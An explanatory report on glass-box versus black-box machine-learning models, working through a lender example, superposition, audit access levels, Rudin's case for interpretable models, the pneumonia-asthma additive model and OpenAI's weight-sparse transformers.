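# Glass-box and black-box models, and what it takes to inspect a model during training

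## What glass-box, black-box and inspectable mean

In machine learning, people can follow how a glass-box model produces its answers, but not how a black-box model does. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Some models are short enough to work out on paper. Others, including the large language models that power chatbots, contain billions of numbers, and a developer who can see all of them still won't know why the model gave a particular answer. The difference matters most in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where a wrong answer can deprive a person of treatment, money or liberty.

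A lender's problem, with invented figures, shows the contrast on a small scale. The lender wants to predict how many days late a borrower's payments will run over the coming year. It knows three things about each applicant: missed payments in the past year (m), years in the current job (y) and debt as a percentage of income (d). One model is a scoring formula with three terms and a starting value:

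days late = 10 + 8m − 2y + 0.5d

An applicant with two missed payments, five years in the job and debts at 30% of income gets 10 + 16 − 10 + 15, or 31 days. The other model is a very small neural network. It passes the same inputs through two intermediate units, called neurons, before it produces an answer:

h₁ = 2m + y + 0.5d + 1, or zero if the sum is negative

h₂ = −2m + 2y + 0.25d + 3, or zero if the sum is negative

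days late = 14 + 2h₁ − 2h₂

For the same applicant, h₁ is 25, h₂ is 16.5, and the prediction is again 31. The two models agree on every applicant for whom both sums are positive. If the lender's records contain only such applicants, the models fit the records equally well.

### How training sets the numbers

In this report, a model's weights are all its adjustable numbers, including the constants, which textbooks call biases. The formula has four weights and the network has eleven. The values 25 and 16.5 are activations, numbers that the network computes internally while it processes one input.

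Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. Each step needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, describes this kind of learning as a search for a function whose predictions are close to the true values, followed by a test on examples the search did not use. If the applicant above paid 35 days late, the prediction was four days short, and a squared-error loss would be 16.

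The computer then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and how steeply the loss would fall. In the formula, the slope for the weight on missed payments is 2 × (31 − 35) × 2, or −16. The minus sign means that increasing the weight would lower the loss, so a step size of 0.001 moves the weight from 8 to 8.016. In the network, the weight that carries missed payments into h₁ has a slope of −32, because its effect on the answer is also multiplied by h₁'s weight of 2. In a deeper network, the computer works back from the output through every layer in the same way. It then repeats the process with the next examples. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) ran 20,000 to 80,000 such steps on networks far smaller than a language model, with 2,048 to 8,192 new examples at each step.

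A language model learns by the same loop. Its input is a stretch of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicted the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. From time to time, the developers save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. A series of checkpoints records how the weights changed during training.

### Why holding every weight is not understanding

Räz observes that the parameters of a linear model translate directly into its behaviour. The 8 in the lender's formula means that each missed payment adds eight days, for every applicant. In the network, each year in the job takes two days off the prediction, but reading a single path in the same way would suggest that a long career makes people pay later. The weight from years in the job into h₁ is positive, and h₁ raises the prediction. The total is negative because the effect through h₂ takes off four days a year.

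Even that figure holds only while both neurons are active. For an applicant with six missed payments, a new job and debts at 20% of income, the sum for h₂ is negative, so the neuron outputs zero, and the network predicts 60 days where the formula predicts 68. A seventh missed payment would add four days instead of eight. A patient reader can work this out from eleven weights, but nobody can do so from billions. MinnaLearn's teaching text *Glass-box and black-box AI* makes the general point that anyone may inspect the calculations of a deep network and still have no practical idea what the numbers mean for the task.

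Size is part of the trouble, but researchers give superposition as the main reason. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) begin with an ideal case, an image classifier in which each neuron responds to one recognisable property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. They call such a property a feature, though they admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. Some neurons do respond to a single feature, but the paper reports that this seems rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

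Superposition would explain such neurons. In superposition, a network stores each feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and it stores more features than the space has dimensions. The directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, and the features can't each have their own neuron. The lender's network has this geometry because it has three inputs and only two neurons. One missed payment changes the pair of activations by (2, −2), one year in the job changes it by (1, 2), and one percentage point of debt changes it by (0.5, 0.25). An applicant with three missed payments, seven years in the job and debts at 22% of income produces the activations 25 and 16.5. The applicant with two missed payments, five years and 30% produces the same activations, so the two applicants can't be distinguished from their activations alone. If the columns of W are the feature directions, Elhage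 and colleagues say a network exhibits superposition when WᵀW has no inverse, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions.

If only one of the three inputs were nonzero at a time, the ambiguity would disappear, because the three directions are distinct. This condition is called sparsity, and it makes superposition workable. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The drawback is interference, because each active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours.

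Spaces with more dimensions can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions, although not as many as people sometimes claim. In 100 dimensions, a standard bound that Liu and colleagues use implies that any set of 100,000 directions includes at least one pair almost six degrees off perpendicular. This rules out a popular estimate, repeated in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), that all 100,000 can be at 88 to 92 degrees to one another. In 4,096 dimensions, the same bound falls below one degree. An arrangement there with the same angle between every pair could in principle hold up to about 8.4 million directions, since the maximum for m dimensions is m(m + 1)/2.

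Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. Liu and colleagues have since studied four families of openly available language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured how much the tokens' directions overlap in the model's final layer. The mean squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as their theory of strong superposition predicts. This is good evidence that real models pack many tokens into few dimensions, but less direct evidence about the middle layers, where analysts most want to find concepts. The study also found that, among toy networks of equal width, those with stronger superposition reached a lower loss. If that carries over to real models, ordinary training favors stronger superposition, which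 makes neurons hard to read.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of neurons with mixed meanings. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues, in which random starting weights alone produce such neurons, even when neurons outnumber features. Adding neurons to a network would therefore not guarantee that each one has a single meaning.

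### Boxes and access to them

The modern phrase "black box" comes from wartime radar research. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures, and engineers could work with a unit by knowing what went in and what came out. W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the idea, and in 1961 Norbert Wiener contrasted black boxes with white boxes, which are built to a known plan. Claude Shannon had shown that indefinitely many internal structures can produce the same external behaviour in an electrical network. The lender's two models are an example of this, at least for the applicants in its records.

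The term "glass box" was in use for teaching computing to novices by 1981. It now has a technical sense in machine learning. In *InterpretML*, a Microsoft software package, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) applied it to models designed to be interpretable. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, also emphasizes design, and describes a glass box as easy to describe accurately and easy to alter. *DNAMite* (2024) sets a stricter test, that a collection of simple plots must describe the model completely. The lender's formula passes with three straight lines, one for each input, and additive models pass with curves. The network fails because the effect of a missed payment depends on the other two inputs once a neuron can switch off.

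White-box access is a different matter, since it concerns what somebody is allowed to see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels:

- Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and study the outputs. The lender's auditor could invent applicants and note the predictions.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, for instance some activations.
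- White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, together with the ability to train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and training procedure, but usually not the training data. Its definition doesn't mention earlier checkpoints, so an auditor with full access to a finished model may be unable to see how it developed during training.

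People's access to a model does not depend on how easy the model is to understand. If the lender keeps its formula secret, outsiders have only black-box access to a glass-box model. Once a developer publishes a language model's weights, everyone has white-box access to a black-box model.

### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used "interpretable" as though everyone agreed on its meaning, and he distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

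Lipton calls the strictest sense of transparency simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but he argues that human capacity is limited enough to keep disagreement fairly narrow. The lender's formula easily qualifies, and so does its network, which needs eight multiplications and two checks for a negative sum. Simulatability therefore depends more on a model's size than on its family, and Lipton accepts that a compact neural network may well be more transparent than a linear model with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree.

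Decomposability requires that each input, weight and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. The lender's formula meets this requirement because each term has a plain description, but nobody has a name for h₁ in the other model. Lipton warns that the meaning of even a readable weight can depend on which other inputs the model includes. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the 8 for each missed payment might shrink if the lender added income to the formula.

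Lipton's remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution. For modern deep networks, he wrote, nobody could guarantee in advance that the procedure would work on a new problem. The lender's network shows one small obstacle to uniqueness, since swapping its two neurons, together with their weights, leaves the predictions unchanged.

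Later authors have not always used the term in this sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's three terms but takes the last to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, a standard that any network with published weights could arguably meet. This definition also leaves out how training produced the model, which is the part of Lipton's scheme that matters most for inspecting training.

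### Parts that lie on the path of computation

Lipton also discusses post-hoc explanations, which people produce for a model after training. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for distinguishing these from intrinsic, or built-in, interpretability. A model is intrinsically interpretable if it computes its output using its readable parts, so that changing those parts changes the output.

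The lender's formula meets the test because changing the 8 to a 5 lowers the prediction for the applicant with two missed payments from 31 days to 25. If an analyst fits a second formula to the network's answers, that formula might be just as easy to read and, for most applicants, just as accurate. But editing it would not change the network, which would still predict 31 days. The second formula is a post-hoc explanation, and it can misdescribe the network because it is a separate model. The lender's formula doesn't have this problem because it makes the predictions itself.

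Every weight in a black-box network also lies on the path of computation, so the test depends heavily on the word "readable", and the survey concedes that the field has no accepted measure of readability. Some methods intervene on a network's own components and observe how the output changes. Gao and colleagues class these methods as post-hoc because analysts found the components in a finished model and no designer put them there to be read. Some concept bottlenecks are mixed cases. In a concept bottleneck, the prediction must pass through a layer of concepts that people have named, but some versions add a side channel around that layer to recover lost accuracy. The survey counts these versions as intrinsic but says that they give up part of the correspondence between explanation and computation.

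### What "inspectable during training" can mean

People use the phrase for three quite different arrangements.

One way to make a model inspectable during training is to give it a form that keeps every checkpoint readable. An early checkpoint of the lender's formula might be 4 + 5m − y + 0.2d, and anyone could see which weights still had to change. Gao and colleagues describe a similar approach for language models, in which developers hold most of the connections at zero throughout training instead of pruning a finished model. Readable checkpoints show what the model is at each point, but they do not explain why training moved it from one to the next, which is the question Lipton's algorithmic transparency addresses.

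Alternatively, observers can leave the model's form unchanged and record and analyse training as it runs. For the lender's network, they would save the eleven weights at intervals and look for when h₂ began to lower predictions. Large models need more tools, including probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations), sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features) and systematic comparisons of checkpoints. The resulting history is only as good as the tools. Räz also distinguishes understanding how a model arises through training from understanding the trained model, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

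The phrase can also refer to written reasoning. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can read it during training. The lender's network cannot do this, but a language model assessing the same applicant might write that two missed payments count for more than five years in a steady job. Developers could read that sentence without access to the weights or any knowledge of superposition, but it may not describe the model's computation accurately. Lipton discusses an early system in which one model chose actions and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, put the first model's strategy into words. He notes that these explanations might misdescribe the agent's decisions however plausible they sounded. Gao and colleagues raise the same worry about explanations that language models generate for themselves.

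### Three positions

Some researchers think developers should build models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019, and the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), goes further, suggesting that the law could require such models wherever they perform as well as black boxes. Others would train a model first and explain it afterwards. Lipton writes that this lets analysts interpret an opaque model without sacrificing its predictive performance. A third group would use a model's internals to guide its training. For example, CoCoMix, a method in Gao and colleagues' survey, trains a language model to predict both the next token and concepts from a sparse autoencoder.

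## The case for models simple enough to read

Much of the case for glass-box models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that explanations added to a black-box model are unreliable, and that for many important decisions a readable model would predict just as well.

### Why a stand-in must be wrong somewhere

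Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, readable model that imitates most of a black-box model's answers. She writes that "explanations must be wrong", because if the imitation were perfect, users could discard the black-box model and use the readable one instead. An explanatory model that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case in ten, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

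Suppose the lender predicts with the neural network but shows borrowers the three-term formula as an explanation. The applicant with six missed payments would expect a seventh to add eight days, but in the network it adds four.

A stand-in can also match a model's predictions while relying on different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the fitted model depended on race even with age and criminal history included, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear stand-in could depend on race even if COMPAS never uses it. She doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race, and outsiders can't easily check because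 its owner keeps the formula secret. She suggests calling such stand-ins summaries of predictions.

Her argument doesn't show how large the errors are. A stand-in that fails only for applicants the lender never meets might do little harm, although the lender would have to check. The argument also applies only to tools that imitate the network. Gao and colleagues point out that some post-hoc tools intervene on the network itself. For example, an analyst could set h₂ to zero for the applicant with two missed payments. The prediction would rise from 31 days to 64, so h₂ lowers this applicant's prediction by exactly 33 days, a figure measured on the network rather than on a copy.

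For the applicant with six missed payments, however, h₂ is already zero, so the same intervention changes nothing. Neither result gives h₂ a meaning a borrower would recognise. Gao and colleagues accept that interventions are more faithful locally, but say such fine-grained findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Interventions therefore answer Rudin's logical point but don't solve the lender's practical problem of telling borrowers how the model works.

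### Why a readable model may exist

Rudin's other claim depends on the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The models within a chosen margin of the best accuracy form the Rashomon set. If the lender's records contain only applicants for whom both neurons are active, the formula and the network both belong to the set. Rudin argues that a large and varied Rashomon set probably contains a model that people can read.

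Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses a geometric picture to support the view that an accurate simple model probably exists. If a complicated curve fits the data, curves close to it will fit almost as well, and some of them will be simpler if there is enough room around it, which noise in the data creates. A problem is noisy when people with identical records can have different outcomes, for instance because some borrowers fall ill without the lender knowing. A very flexible model then fits chance patterns in the training records and does worse on new cases, which pushes analysts towards simpler families of models.

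The share of models in a family that perform well, called the Rashomon ratio, tends to be larger in simpler families. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that the ratio fell on 19 datasets as decision trees and linear models became more complex. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which one can prove that a simpler model exists before finding it. When those assumptions don't hold, the argument makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset.

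Rudin's confidence comes partly from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models, so they could point out problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions considerably.

Rudin accepts that the argument is weaker where there is little noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and complex neural networks dominate image recognition. She puts language in the same category, which is debatable because, by her definition, predicting the next token is noisy, since the same opening words can continue in many ways. But noise alone evidently isn't enough to produce a short, readable language model. Her argument also requires that simple functions can approximate complex ones well, and this probably isn't true for language.

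Rudin describes a compromise for images. Her colleagues added a layer to a neural network to compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons are part of how it makes its prediction. She reports roughly the same accuracy as the original networks. The earlier layers are still an ordinary deep network, so people can see which patches the model matched but not why their similarity scores were high.

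The Rashomon effect is also a problem for post-hoc explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model from the set of equally accurate ones. Another training run could produce one with different internals. The paper cites work by Brunet and colleagues in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave contradictory explanations, with the same input raising the prediction in one model and lowering it in another.

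A glass-box model is also only one member of the set. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because an expert can choose the member that makes the most sense without losing accuracy. The choice doesn't show what causes the outcome, though, and she warns against reading a purely predictive model as causal.

### Rule lists and the search for a good one

A readable model can exist and still be hard to find, as rule lists show. A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first statement that applies. Rudin gives a list that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, based on data from Broward County, Florida:

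- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS have similar error rates on the Broward County data, but COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks independently mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. The list is also easier to criticise. Anyone can object to its use of sex, and a judge can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores it too.

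A program called CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, produced the list. It searches for the lowest value of this score:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. At 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Older programs such as CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, add conditions one at a time and then prune the unhelpful ones. Rudin says this shortcut may produce 200 conditions when five would have been as accurate.

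CORELS guarantees the lowest score without trying every list, which might take a laptop until the end of the universe. It relies on theorems that rule out large groups of lists at once. In an invented example, the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 32% of cases, for a score of 0.35. The search then reaches lists that start with a particular pair of rules, which together misclassify 34% of all cases. Later rules can't correct these errors, because they apply only to people the earlier rules didn't cover. Every list that starts with this pair must therefore score at least 0.36, so the program can discard them all. CORELS also stores intermediate results to avoid repeating work, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

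The guarantee applies only to the chosen score, the training data and the family of rules, so it doesn't make arrest records a fair measure of crime.

Like Kayser-Bril, Rudin suggests a legal ban on black-box models wherever an interpretable model performs as well, though only for certain high-stakes decisions. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that readable models can take more computation and expert time to build. She also concedes that companies have little reason to develop them, since it is hard to charge for each use of a three-line rule.

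### Additive models and how an EBM learns

Rule lists make abrupt distinctions, but many risks change gradually. A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve, and g is a link function that puts the outcome on a scale where the terms can be added. The lender's formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and g leaves the outcome unchanged. With curves, the effect of another year of age can depend on the person's age, but not on the other inputs.

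The effect of one input sometimes depends on the value of another. GA²M extends the generalized additive model (GAM) with terms that depend on two inputs at once, and readers can inspect each of these terms as a heat map. Training first fits the best GAM, then ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the top few. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on data left out of the fitting, determines how many pairs to keep.

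The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is a fast implementation of GA²M in Microsoft's InterpretML package. Boosting builds a model from many small corrections. With invented figures, training on the lender's records might go as follows:

1. Every borrower starts with the same prediction, the average of 20 days late. The program calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the actual delays and the predictions.
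2. Using only missed payments, the program fits a tiny decision tree to the residuals. The quarter of borrowers with two or more missed payments paid 15 days later than predicted on average, and the others paid five days earlier.
3. The program applies only a fraction of this correction. With a learning rate of 0.04, the curve for missed payments rises by 0.6 days at two or more and falls by 0.2 days below that.
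4. The program recalculates the residuals and does the same for years in the job, then for debt, and then returns to missed payments.

After perhaps thousands of rounds, the program adds up the trees for each input into a single curve, which it stores as a lookup table. To make a prediction, it looks up one number for each input and adds these numbers to the starting value. If the model includes terms for pairs of inputs, the program fits them afterwards.

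Nori and colleagues explain that the order of the inputs does not matter because the steps are very small. Rotating through the inputs also helps when they overlap. If borrowers with many missed payments also tend to have large debts, a big first step on missed payments could attribute to them an effect that is partly due to debt. The method trains more slowly than similar ones. InterpretML's current default settings allow up to 25,000 rounds and include some greedy steps, which depart from strict rotation. The description above therefore fits version 0.5.0 and earlier more closely.

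### The pneumonia model

When the outcome is yes or no, an additive model usually works in log-odds. The odds of death, for example, are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a model for pneumonia patients starts at −2.0, and one patient's age adds 0.9, asthma subtracts 0.3 and blood pressure adds 0.4. The total is −1.0, which gives a risk of death of 1/(1 + e¹), or about 27%.

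A doctor would question the minus sign on asthma, because asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous. Setting that term to zero changes the total to −0.7 and the risk to about 33%. The doctor can make this correction without retraining the model or changing the other terms.

These figures are invented, but a real model produced the same surprising result. In 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, described a GA²M for 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom about 11% had died. It was meant to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat outside hospital. The model had 46 single-input terms and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and it was slightly more accurate on test patients than the other methods tested. It also gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death.

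In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The model's inputs did not include that treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it might have withheld the care that had kept asthmatic patients alive.

Researchers had met the problem in the 1990s, when neural networks were the most accurate models in an earlier pneumonia project. A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned it too. They knew ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma input and retraining, but they couldn't tell what else might be wrong with the networks. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler model whose weights they could read and correct.

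The later model suggests they were right to worry. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract about the same work, adds that the rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the old neural network had learned both patterns, which they recognised only when they saw the GAM.

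Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the asthma term: delete it, or have an expert redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented case, changing −0.3 to +0.3 would bring the risk to about 40%. The readable model made the error easy to find, but correcting it takes medical judgement. Hospitals seldom left asthmatic patients without intensive care, so it isn't easy to determine from the data which value is right. Other terms that overlap with asthma may still carry part of its effect.

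Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model suitable for health insurers, who can assume that patients will get the usual treatment, but not for treatment decisions.

### Whether users notice a model's mistakes

Showing people a model's weights doesn't necessarily help them notice its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, usually with the help of a linear model.

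In the first experiment, 998 people worked with a model and 252 worked without one. The model used either eight inputs or two, floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw its weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. On the ten ordinary test apartments, all the versions gave the same rounded predictions, so differences in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

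Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed more accurately than everyone else (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). Participants then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input model's weights followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-input version as a black box (p = 0.5). Following it would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on these apartments.

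The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, which was far too high. Participants who saw the weights moved away from this prediction less than those who did not (p = 0.003). For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly on this measure. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had much the same results.

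Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the model's weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its errors no worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants read a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one. These results fit the distraction explanation, although the researchers inferred it from people's estimates rather than measuring attention directly.

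The experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the participants were not specialists. Doctors or loan officers might do better with models in their own field. The researchers found the flaw by reading the weights, saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and chose the unusual apartments to exploit this. Caruana and colleagues also found the asthma problem by examining the model as a whole, whereas the participants had to read the weights while pricing one apartment after another. An organisation that adopts a glass-box model would be wise to have specialists review it before use rather than rely on each user to catch its mistakes.

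## Language models trained with few connections

Rule lists and additive models suit tables of data about patients or borrowers, but no short formula is likely to predict text well. Some researchers have therefore kept the neural network and restricted it to make its parts easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced almost all of a language model's weights to be zero.

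Their models are small transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Each layer in turn reads from this stream and adds to it. Some layers contain neurons like the lender's, which work on one token at a time. Attention layers carry information between tokens. Each attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far, and copies more of a token's value when its key matches the query well.

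### Keeping only the largest weights

Training follows the usual loop, except that after each update the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all of them at first, then a steadily smaller share over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if it grows large enough to displace another.

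Suppose the program keeps three of the six weights that carry inputs into the lender's neurons, and leaves the constants alone. The result is:

h₁ = 2m + 1

h₂ = −2m + 2y + 3

The first neuron now depends only on missed payments, so it is easy to name. But debt no longer has any effect, and the prediction for the applicant with two missed payments drops from 31 days to 6. Later training steps would have to adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

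Leo Gao and colleagues reduce this loss by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. A wider network has room for separate neurons, and because each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, training is less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

This sparsity differs from the kind in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, where each feature was rarely active. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao explains that zero weights instead guarantee that most features are not connected to one another.

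The models were not readable early in training, when they were still nearly as dense as ordinary networks. They reached their final sparsity about halfway through training, except for the largest and sparsest models, which took 80% of training.

### How pruning isolates a circuit

The models learned from about 35 billion tokens of Python code that OpenAI had generated with its GPT-4 models. To see how the trained models worked, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must determine from an earlier line whether a variable holds a set or a string.

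For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still perform the task. They describe this part as a circuit of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes.

The circuit search gives every node a switch. A node that is switched off outputs its average activation over the training text for every prompt, so it can't carry information about the current one. The search looks for the switch settings that minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. CORELS, the rule-list program, uses a similar score. Unlike CORELS, the circuit search can't guarantee that it finds the best settings, and the researchers had to remove some useless nodes by hand.

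Pruning had to reach a task loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark, so it acts as a quote detector. A second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes, so it records the type.
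2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a constant positive number. It therefore matches the token with the high key, which is the opening quote, and the head copies that token's type.
4. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

A reader can follow this account without a second model to explain it, but it covers only a small part of the network. This circuit's two neurons and attention channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine. Only some of these nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

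In the bracket task, the model must close a list of numbers with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. Certain channels respond to each opening bracket. An attention head gives equal weight to all the tokens so far, so it averages this signal, and the average represents the depth of nesting. A second head applies a threshold to the average, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

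Leo Gao and colleagues saw that using an average to count brackets should fail on long lists. With invented figures, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model would treat the nested list as flat. The researchers tried long nested lists on the unpruned model, and it made the expected mistake of predicting a single closing bracket. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment beforehand. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

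The researchers used the circuit to predict errors they had not yet seen, which is better evidence than a tidy diagram. But the cases were favourable, since the researchers chose three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple. They spent about a day on each. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly readable. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, then uses the name to look up the type later. The researchers thought this circuit and the one for brackets might be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

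### What sparsity gains and costs

The researchers pruned a sparse model and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text, and the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. When they instead froze the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models ease this trade-off. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. Longer training also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

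The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of this gap comes from hardware, because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the fast units mostly multiply by zero. Part of the gradient calculation also remains dense, because it is used to identify which zero weights might need to become nonzero again. Leo Gao and colleagues expect to narrow the gap but not to close it.

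They therefore don't propose to build the most capable models this way. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao says the main hope is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He has also called interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach", which he accepts because it makes the circuits clean. His work is probably the best-known attempt to build interpretability into a language model, but he values it mostly as a way to study how such models work.

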